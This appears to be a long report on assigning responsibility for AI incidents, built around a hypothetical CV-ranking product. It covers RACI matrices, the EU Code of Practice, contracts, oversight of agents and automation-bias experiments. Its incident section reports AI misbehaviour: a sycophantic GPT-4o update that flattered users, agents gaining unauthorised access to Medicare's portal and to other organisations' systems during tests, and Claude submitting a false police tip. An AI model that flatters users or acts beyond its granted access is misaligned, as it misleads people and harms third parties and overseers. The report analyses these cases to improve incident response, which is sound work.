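The duty engineer does the work in five rows of the matrix. On the night of an incident, that engineer would have to declare it, save the evidence and roll back within a few hours, so a second engineer should be on call. The supplier is not accountable for anything in the matrix, even though a rollback depends on the supplier keeping the old model available.

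### Deputies, nights and weekends

Naming a person in a responsibility matrix doesn't help if she can't be reached, for example because she is on a plane. The employer's rejection e-mails go out at midnight, so someone must be available to fill the overseer's role every night they are sent.

| Role | Deputy | Out-of-hours cover | What this person may stop without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Head of engineering | On call day and night | The product, for every employer |
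| Duty engineer | Second engineer | On call day and night | The ranking, for every employer |
| Provider's legal officer | Outside law firm | By phone, including weekends | Nothing |
| Overseer | Recruiter with the same training | 18:00 to midnight whenever e-mails are due | The e-mails and the ranking, for this employer |
| Head of recruitment | Deputy head | By phone, including weekends | The e-mails and the ranking, for this employer |
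| Supplier's incident contact | Supplier's support line | As the contract provides | Nothing in the CV product |

Nobody needs to cover for the head of product at night if the provider requires his or his deputy's approval for every release. If the commander doesn't answer within ten minutes, the duty engineer calls the deputy, and takes command if the deputy doesn't answer within another ten. The e-mail program should send rejections only after someone has recorded that evening's age count, so that none go out if both the overseer and her deputy are ill.

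The employer should put the right to stop the product in writing. For the overseer, it could write: "You may hold the rejection e-mails and switch off the ranking whenever you suspect unfair results. You don't need permission or proof. Tell the incident commander within 15 minutes. We will not penalise you for a stop made in good faith." The head of recruitment should not be able to switch the ranking back on over the overseer's objection, because he could then overrule any stop he disagreed with.

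Random variation alone would trigger the plan's daily limit about five times a year, and each false alarm would delay 900 e-mails, probably by a day. The employer should accept these delays, because each day a real fault goes undetected, another 200 older applicants are ranked unfairly.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models follow a different scheme if they sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under Measure 8.1, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting expected this part of the Code to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The CV provider is not one of them, but its model supplier may be.

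| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest RACI role |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee that supervises management, or an independent body | None |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, and managers below them | Accountable at the top, responsible below |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Consulted, but with a duty to assess the risks |
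| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the risk processes are adequate | None |

Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member, and their board can assess the risk processes itself from time to time.

RACI divides the work on one activity, whereas Measure 8.1 separates the people who run the business from those who check its risks. A valid RACI matrix can still let the head of product both approve an update and decide whether the tests were good enough. The CV matrix has this weakness, since the engineer who tests an update may work for the head of product who wants to ship it. The provider could apply the separation in Measure 8.1 by having someone outside the product team sign off the age test. But Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who switches a model off at night, so a model supplier needs a matrix as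 well.

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* makes a similar separation for boards. It asks for cybersecurity owners among both executive and non-executive directors, with formal reports at least quarterly.

On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret these duties, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It analyses the wording, context and purpose of Measure 8.1, takes account of proportionality, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The result is a set of priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which the report treats as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification. The wording of the Code already suggests some questions that a company could ask itself:

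- Which committee or independent body oversees systemic risk?
- Do the executives who own the risk also run the activities that create it?
- Is the executive who monitors the risk free of research and product duties?
- Who gives the board assurance, and does an internal audit function support that person?
- Do all these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power?
- Does the company's safety framework describe the whole arrangement?

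*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper, notes that the Code lets each company decide how to structure its assurance function and whether to have outsiders perform it.

Vague wording can look like an assignment of responsibility. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 25% on whether it designates people to advise and challenge management on risk. The framework mentioned internal and external feedback, but in qualified terms. For example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would "likely" seek feedback before deciding high-stakes issues.

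Knowing who is responsible also doesn't reveal what they decided. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies are not required to disclose what they count as safe or when they stop testing as decisions they have made. The Code partly addresses this criticism by requiring signatories to keep track of key decisions about systemic risk and provide them to the AI Office on request.

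### Objections to the method

Little research supports RACI, as Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge, and Engel and Duske's interviews do not provide the missing evidence. A company can at least test its own matrix. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an attack scenario every quarter and running practical drills that test containment and measure response times. For example, the CV provider and the employer could feed a false age count of eight into a test copy of the product one evening without warning. They would time how long the overseer took to hold the e-mails, and they would call the commander's deputy to see whether anyone answered.

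The companies should also record each time someone asks who decides. Kacianka and Pretschner list such questions among the signs that people have come to understand their roles differently. The companies would learn from a bad result what to fix, although a good result would not prove that the matrix caused it.

A more practical objection is that a table gives nobody real authority. The overseer may be accountable for switching off the ranking while her account doesn't let her do it, or while her manager expects her to ask first. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. This is right, but decision rights need an owner too. For every A in the matrix, the company should be able to identify the software permission, written authority and working hours that go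 with it. If any of these is missing, the company should supply it or make someone else accountable.

Accountability also requires somebody to answer to. One definition that Kacianka and Pretschner discuss includes a second party with the right to demand an explanation and to impose sanctions if they don't get one. RACI has no letter for this second party. The CV provider could add a column showing whom each accountable person reports to. For the incident commander, this might be the chief executive.

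Responsibility can still spread across so many people that nobody feels it. *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, by the consultancy Crowe, quotes a practitioner who was trying to build a RACI matrix while "everyone thinks AI is someone else's problem". In the CV case, the supplier released a new model, the head of product approved the update, an engineer ran the usual tests, and the head of recruitment monitored the number of CVs processed. Each may have done their job, but the fault got through because nobody was assigned to test how updates affected older applicants.

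Having one accountable person per row doesn't cover a task that is missing from the matrix, so somebody must also be accountable for the matrix itself, including what it leaves out. CDO Magazine's *AI Governance* argues that this can't be a committee, since committees only coordinate the people who own AI systems. It calls for a named person whose performance review reflects how well the company governs the model. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits Engel and Duske's finding about central accountability. At the CV provider, the chief executive could take the role and review the matrix after every incident and drill.

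A single accountable person can also become a scapegoat. Kacianka and Pretschner warn that what people call "pilot error" often comes from a complex interaction between pilots and technical systems. If the overseer misses a low count on a busy evening, she should explain what happened, but reviewers should still ask why an update in that state reached her.

### Contracts between the three companies

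The provider can write "R" in the supplier's column, but the supplier has no duty to read the table. Only a contract or a law can bind it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises companies to define incident roles in their contracts with model suppliers and cloud services. For the CV product, useful terms might include these:

| Promise | Made by | Made to |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice before retiring a model, and longer access during an investigation | Supplier | Provider |
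| A person who answers incident calls within an hour, day or night | Supplier | Provider |
| Five working days' notice of a new model or prompt | Provider | Employer |
| Daily age figures, and an off switch that works without the provider's help | Provider | Employer |
| An age count every evening, and a call within 15 minutes if it is too low | Employer | Provider |
| Two joint drills a year | Provider and employer | Each other |

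A provider may find it hard to get a supplier to accept responsibilities by contract. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* quotes the research firm Gartner as saying that most software and cloud contracts contain no explicit commitment to responsible AI, while others disclaim liability for what the system produces. A small provider may be unable to change a large supplier's standard terms. In that case, it should assign the supplier only what the contract commits it to, and plan to handle incidents without the supplier's help.

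The provider doesn't have to rely entirely on the contract. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, a supplier that follows the Code must give documentation about its model to the companies that build on it. If the model has systemic risk, the supplier must also tell these companies about any direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The supplier has reason to want their reports, because its own first report to the AI Office must describe the chain of events and the people affected. In the CV case, the provider and the employer have most of this information.

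The employer can pay the provider to watch the rankings, but Article 26 of the AI Act still requires the employer to staff human oversight. Applicants are not parties to the companies' contracts, so the terms do not settle what applicants can claim. The European Union has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a discussion with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, covers the gaps this leaves, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility across a chain of companies. The provider and the employer should therefore agree in advance who pays for re-ranking applicants and for any claims.

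### AI agents as responsible parties

Suppose the employer gives the evening age count to an AI agent, which collects the rankings, counts the applicants over 50 and raises the alarm. The matrix can reasonably list the agent as responsible because it does the work, but the overseer should remain accountable.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what an AI agent would need in order to take part in accountability itself. It describes a process in which one party explains its conduct, and another questions the explanation, passes judgement and may impose a sanction. An agent could do some of this by producing a log and answering questions about it. The paper suggests that a rational agent would put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions, but presents this as part of a research agenda. It also discusses remedies such as compensation and changes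 that prevent a repeat. The agent in the example could run a ranking again, but the companies would have to provide the other remedies, because the agent has no money to compensate a 54-year-old applicant and no power over how the provider tests its updates.

An entry for an agent should also specify what it may do. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into access to data, rights to make inferences, rights to use tools and rights to act. The age-count agent could have these limits:

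- It may read birth dates and rankings, but not the rest of the CVs.
- It may calculate the share of applicants over 50, but not guess anyone's health or family situation.
- It may use the hold function in the e-mail program, but no other tool that changes anything.
- It may hold the e-mails, but not release them or switch the ranking back on.

The accountable person must be able to see what the agent did and stop it. The overseer can't recheck 1,000 applications every evening, but she can set the agent's limits, repeat the count by hand once a week and respond to its alarms. Without the time or the access to do this, she would be accountable for an agent she couldn't oversee. The agent should also run on a different model from the one that does the ranking, or do the count with ordinary code, so that one faulty model doesn't affect both.

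The bank prototype in *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) gave a business manager, a data scientist, an auditor, an ethics lead and a customer each a separate agent, through which they could question or steer a credit-scoring system. In five scripted scenarios in a test environment, the design met all six of its objectives, and the roles could detect and correct a bias linked to postcodes. Scripted scenarios can't show whether busy staff would notice such a bias unprompted. According to the paper, companies still lack reliable ways to switch off autonomous systems that go wrong. The employer should therefore test the agent's off switch in the same drill as the ranking's, and make sure the overseer can count the applicants without the agent.

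## What past incidents and surveys show

Companies rarely publish the dates an outsider would need to judge their response to an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have published them for four recent incidents. One involved a product that customers were using. In the other three, an AI agent in a test or internal run reached another organisation's website or computers.

| Incident | Setting | Time to detect | Containment | Time before those affected heard |
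|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Product | 3 days | Partial fix the same night, full rollback about 2 days later | Within 8 days |
| Break-in during a security test at Anthropic, January 2026 | Test | About 7 months | The test had long ended | 7 or 8 months |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Internal agent | Up to 54 days | Repairs under way on day 87 | 83 days |
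| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Test | Up to 81 days | The tip ended up marked as spam | 81 days |

Detection here means the AI company recognised the problem. "Up to" means only the latest possible date is public. Four cases from two companies are too few to show what is typical, but they show how the time was spent in these incidents.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

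OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the response almost day by day. Staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could tell that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, with the prompt change in place, they began a full rollback to the earlier version. It took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The CV plan allows four hours for a rollback. Its service is far smaller,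 but the provider should still time a rollback before relying on that figure.

OpenAI could have stopped the update before its release. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI says only that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell who was accountable for approving the update or whether a tester could have blocked it.

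The user trial was a poor check for this fault because people often enjoy flattery, so a worse model could get a better score. The CV provider could make the same mistake by asking recruiters to rate the new shortlists. If some recruiters already prefer younger candidates, they might rate the faulty update's shortlists highly.

According to OpenAI's early analysis, several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model more sycophantic. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy.

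OpenAI promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when they are hard to measure. It also promised to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

Giving testers' doubts more weight seems sensible, but the argument for it relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers have some doubt about most updates, letting any doubt stop a release would block most of them. A workable rule might require a further test whenever two testers independently describe the same odd behaviour.

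### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

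OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs. The company then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The second delay is harder to excuse than the first, because finding one bad run among billions is difficult, but OpenAI could have sent the agency a short warning while it was still checking the details. OpenAI detected the break-in at Hugging Face faster, but still only learned of it a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

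The delay mattered even though the agent had finished its work within hours, because another intruder could have used the same weakness in the portal until somebody told Services Australia. Only the agency could repair the portal, and switching the agent off in August would not have fixed it. For incidents of this kind, containment includes telling the owner of the affected system.

OpenAI e-mailed the agency at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an address for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found the e-mail almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, began to verify it after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail. Eighty-three of the 88 days between the break-in and the confirmation had passed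 before OpenAI wrote to the agency.

The choice of address may have contributed to the slow start. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* directs people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, rather than through that process. OpenAI's message described a "security vulnerability", which sounds like a weakness no one has exploited yet, but its agent had already exploited it. A clearer message would have put the break-in and its date in the first line.

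The CV provider could easily repeat this mistake by sending its warning to the employer's general recruitment address. A 36-hour delay would include one or two midnights, so another 900 or 1,800 rejections would go out before anyone read the warning. The provider should phone the overseer and keep calling down the list until somebody confirms that the e-mails are on hold.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). A forensic investigation was under way, and the evidence so far suggested that the agent had not accessed personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, because the government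 could not establish that the impact was minor until it knew about the breach.

Albanese set up a government taskforce to examine whether the agent's access was illegal and whether current law is adequate. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian taskforce to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. None of these steps directly sets a deadline for an AI company to warn a system's owner after the company's agent enters the system.

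### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there and indicated it might have information about a case (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators. The harm stopped there because of how the website handled the tip, and Anthropic had no control over that.

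A test that picks live web pages at random will eventually pick one where a false entry could hurt someone. The testers could have foreseen this without predicting anything about Claude, and they could have avoided the problem by using copies of websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged that the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact. It notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to leave out details, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to check the company's judgement about the impact.

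*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is modifying Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is the stronger measure, because a model without the live web can't submit a form to the police even if the new training fails. However, it applies only to internal evaluations, and Anthropic's report also covers internal use of Claude outside them.

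### An incident that the first search missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of what models did in tests.

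Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

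Anthropic then searched much more widely, first scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or around 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the known cases again is a useful check, because a search that missed them would be unreliable, but it is not a demanding one. The four incidents all came from tests built by the same partner, so the search could work well on that type of transcript and still miss incidents in other types. Claude may also overlook some of the same things as the Claude models whose work it was reviewing.

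Disclosing three incidents in July was still better than waiting until September to disclose four. A company can make a first count less likely to mislead by calling it preliminary and explaining what the company has not searched. The CV provider will face the same choice when it lists the applicants whom the faulty update ranked. It could test its search by first choosing 20 applicants it knows were affected, including some who applied to small employers with unusual settings, and checking that all 20 appear on the list.

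### When outsiders notice first or force a response

In other incidents, customers, courts or regulators drove the response. Popchanovska and colleagues trace several of these incidents through public records, but mostly without the dates needed to measure response times.

Air Canada deployed a chatbot on its website that wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, so he paid full price. The airline admitted that the information was misleading and planned to update the chatbot, but it refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

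The airline treated the incident mainly as a fault in the chatbot. Fixing the chatbot would have helped future customers, but the customer in this case had already paid. A response plan therefore needs one person who can approve a correction to the product and one who can approve compensation.

The news site CNET published articles written by an AI tool. The articles contained factual errors and repeated other publishers' phrasing without credit, and CNET eventually corrected more than half of them. Its parent company, Red Ventures, paused AI-generated articles at CNET and other sites, and CNET put warnings on the existing articles while staff reviewed them. CNET had assured readers that a human editor checked the articles before publication, but given the number of corrections, that check seems to have been weak.

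After a 2023 data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while the authority continued to investigate. The company said throughout that it believed it complied with the GDPR.

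A provider with customers in several countries should be able to switch its product off in just one of them. Otherwise, if one authority ordered a shutdown, the provider would have to either disobey or cut off every customer.

### How often each response appears in public records

Popchanovska and colleagues also counted responses across three databases. They started with 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC, a repository of AI and algorithmic controversies, and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. One news article represented each entry. A language model extracted the post-incident actions reported in each article, then assigned up to five types of response to each entry.

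The classification has 32 types in eight groups. It extends an MIT scheme of 23 types of risk control drawn from published frameworks. The MIT scheme covers steps a company can plan, such as monitoring and staged release. The additions include actions that others take against the company, such as lawsuits, and responses that don't reduce risk, such as denial.

The model found no reported response in 2,803 entries, or 29% of the total. A formatting problem excluded nine more, leaving 6,893. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the three databases. The shares add up to more than 100% because many entries have several types of response.

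| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, such as a lawsuit, fine or official order | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigating the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Reporting the incident | 29.2–42.1% |
| Withdrawing or restricting a feature, or limiting where or how people use the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or restrictions on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training, or support for people affected | 10.8–16.5% |
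| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigations appear in 2,250 entries, which is 33% of the classified entries but only 23% of all 9,705. The model recorded the response as "none" in 5% of entries from the AI Incident Database and 35% of those from the OECD's monitor. "None" also covers articles that did not describe an AI incident, so the difference doesn't mean that companies in the OECD's data did less.

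Classifying the responses takes a fair amount of judgement. When two people independently labelled 300 entries, they chose exactly the same set of types for only 27% of them. The model agreed with each person more often than they agreed with each other, matching one exactly on 48% of entries and the other on 55%. However, the model and both people received only the names of the types, not their definitions, so the agreement does not show that the labels fit the definitions.

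Individual entries contain clear errors. Neither CNET entry has a restriction label, even though Red Ventures paused the articles. The entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer does have one, but its source article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different AI product. Such errors matter less in totals for thousands of entries than in any single case, but small differences between percentages in the table probably mean little.

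### What the public records leave out

News coverage determines which incidents enter these databases and which responses appear in them. Lawsuits are easier to report than quiet rollbacks because they produce court documents, a date and two sides to quote. Suppose 10 of 100 incidents end in court and the other 90 end with a rollback. If journalists report nine of the court cases and nine of the rollbacks, half the incidents in a database built from their articles will have ended in court, compared with 10% of all incidents.

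Popchanovska and colleagues expect this effect to inflate the count of legal and financial responses and to hide internal ones such as retraining a model. Chen and colleagues counted rollbacks at Microsoft from internal records, and most of those rollbacks would never have made the news. The most common response in a public database is therefore not necessarily the best way to contain a fault, or even the one companies use most.

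Near misses are also largely missing from the AI Incident Database. It accepts them, but somebody has to publish them first. If the CV employer's evening age count reveals the faulty update in time, nobody complains and no journalist writes about it, whereas an article may follow if the count fails. The database would therefore contain failures of such checks but almost none of their successes, so nobody could use it to calculate how often the checks work. The employer and the provider can calculate this from their own records if they log every alarm, including false ones.

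Denial probably appears less often in the table than in practice, since journalists can report an explicit denial but usually have little to report when a company stays silent. The incidents at Philadelphia and Medicare became public because the companies searched their own records and told the authorities. A company that keeps fewer records, or never searches them, may look safer in a database than one that keeps more records and searches them.

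The databases also mix promises with completed work. An entry gets the same label whether the article reports that a company will retrain its staff or that it already has. This can be misleading. CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, usually the first linked to the incident, so later repairs and reversals can easily be missing.

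Companies' own accounts have a similar problem because they can appear before repairs are finished. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update confirms the rollback, but the new release tests were still a plan when it was published. To show that a repair is complete, a company needs later evidence, such as a test result from the next release. For each action after an incident, the CV provider could record the dates when it promised the action, when it finished it, and when someone outside the team checked that it worked. An action with only the first date should stay open.

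One incident can also appear in more than one database, since the researchers did not remove duplicates between them. This affects any total for all three databases, though not the percentages within each one.

### Surveys of preparedness

No recent academic or official survey appears to show how many organisations have an AI response plan or have practised one. The closest large survey is *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), which covered 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. The researchers worked at Stanford University and Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. They asked about governance, risk management, monitoring and protective measures, and combined the answers into scores for the maturity of each organisation's practices.

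The survey's thousand responses don't represent companies in general. It excluded organisations with annual revenue below about $500 million, so a CV provider with 30 employees could not have taken part. It concentrated on companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, which were probably better prepared than average. Only top executives could answer, and they may know that a response plan exists without knowing whether the duty engineer can find it at night.

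The researchers gave an organisation 100 points for each protective measure it said was fully in operation and zero for any other, then averaged the points. A company with half its measures fully working would therefore score 50, while one with all of them nearly finished would score zero. The researchers asked only about measures for risks that the respondent had selected as relevant, so a CV provider that had not selected discrimination could not have lost points for lacking a test for age bias.

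These choices are reasonable for a study of how far companies have progressed with the risks they recognise, but they make the scores much less useful for incident planning, where a risk that nobody listed can do a company the most harm. A top score would not show that the company had ever practised switching off a product.

Older surveys have similar limits. A 2022 survey by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the Boston Consulting Group, cited by Reuel and colleagues, found that 52% of companies had some kind of responsible AI programme, most of them small in scale. The survey predates most of today's AI products, and a company could have such a programme without an incident response plan.

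A more useful survey would ask for facts that a company can look up: the date of its last drill, how many minutes passed before somebody stopped the product, and which deputy would have taken over. It would ask an executive and an on-call engineer the same questions separately. If the executive reported a tested plan that the engineer had never seen, the researchers would learn more from the disagreement than from either answer alone.

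## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

People who review AI output often accept its mistakes, and neither experience nor training fully prevents this. Researchers study the problem by showing people output with known errors and comparing their decisions with those of people who see correct output or none. Unlike surveys of preparedness, these experiments can show how an AI error changes a person's decision.

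*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People may follow incorrect advice, or they may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A recruiter makes the first mistake by inviting a weak candidate whom the CV product ranked third, and the second by never looking at a strong candidate ranked 300th. Most of the experiments below show people the wrong advice, so they provide more evidence about the first mistake, while the faulty update mainly causes the second.

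### Mammograms and other medical images

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

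| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is far larger than earlier research suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. The mammography figures also don't transfer directly to hospitals, because the AI product was fictitious and hospitals would probably soon stop using a real one that gave wrong ratings 30% of the time.

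Later studies found the same tendency with other images, though not always as strongly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. Students became 9.6 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. If the overall averages held at any error rate, the feedback would reduce average accuracy only if it was wrong more than about three-quarters of the time.

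People who change their minds after seeing AI output may be correcting an oversight rather than showing automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists changed a mammogram rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a reviewer's confidence does not necessarily mean they looked again.

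### Doctors checking a chatbot's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

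The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the errors lowered scores even though reading the advice was optional. The model is now old, which matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A bigger limit is that every doctor was offered AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed version was worse than no AI.

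Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the AI's own errors instead of planted ones. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with links to medical sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study compared each doctor's second answers with their first, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the question twice.

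Someone who accepted every AI answer in the study would have been wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%, while the doctors' final answers were wrong in 128. The doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors but were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right. The AI improved the doctors' accuracy, but their review added more errors than it removed. This might not hold for real patients, because the questions came from public test sets that the AI model may have seen in training.

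### Recruiters and biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States in a CV-screening experiment. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were qualified and had about equally good CVs, while the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants made one choice without AI and then three with recommendations that the researchers had written to favour one group, the other or neither.

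| Recommendations for well-paid jobs | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson concluded that people accept an AI system's bias unless it is obvious. When the bias was moderate, people's choices matched the AI's recommendations so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between them. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still changed their choices under some conditions. Hiring experience did not make a significant difference, although the participants came from an online research panel and few would have screened CVs for a living.

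No single choice was visibly wrong, because the four candidates were equally good and any three were a reasonable choice. Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, and the bias became clear only when the researchers added up hundreds of decisions. Recruiters using the CV product face the same difficulty.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Members of the public first did sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned money according to how well one of their choices had done.

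One group of professionals had no AI, a second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate, but this group was at least as likely to follow its AI as the second group was. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women.

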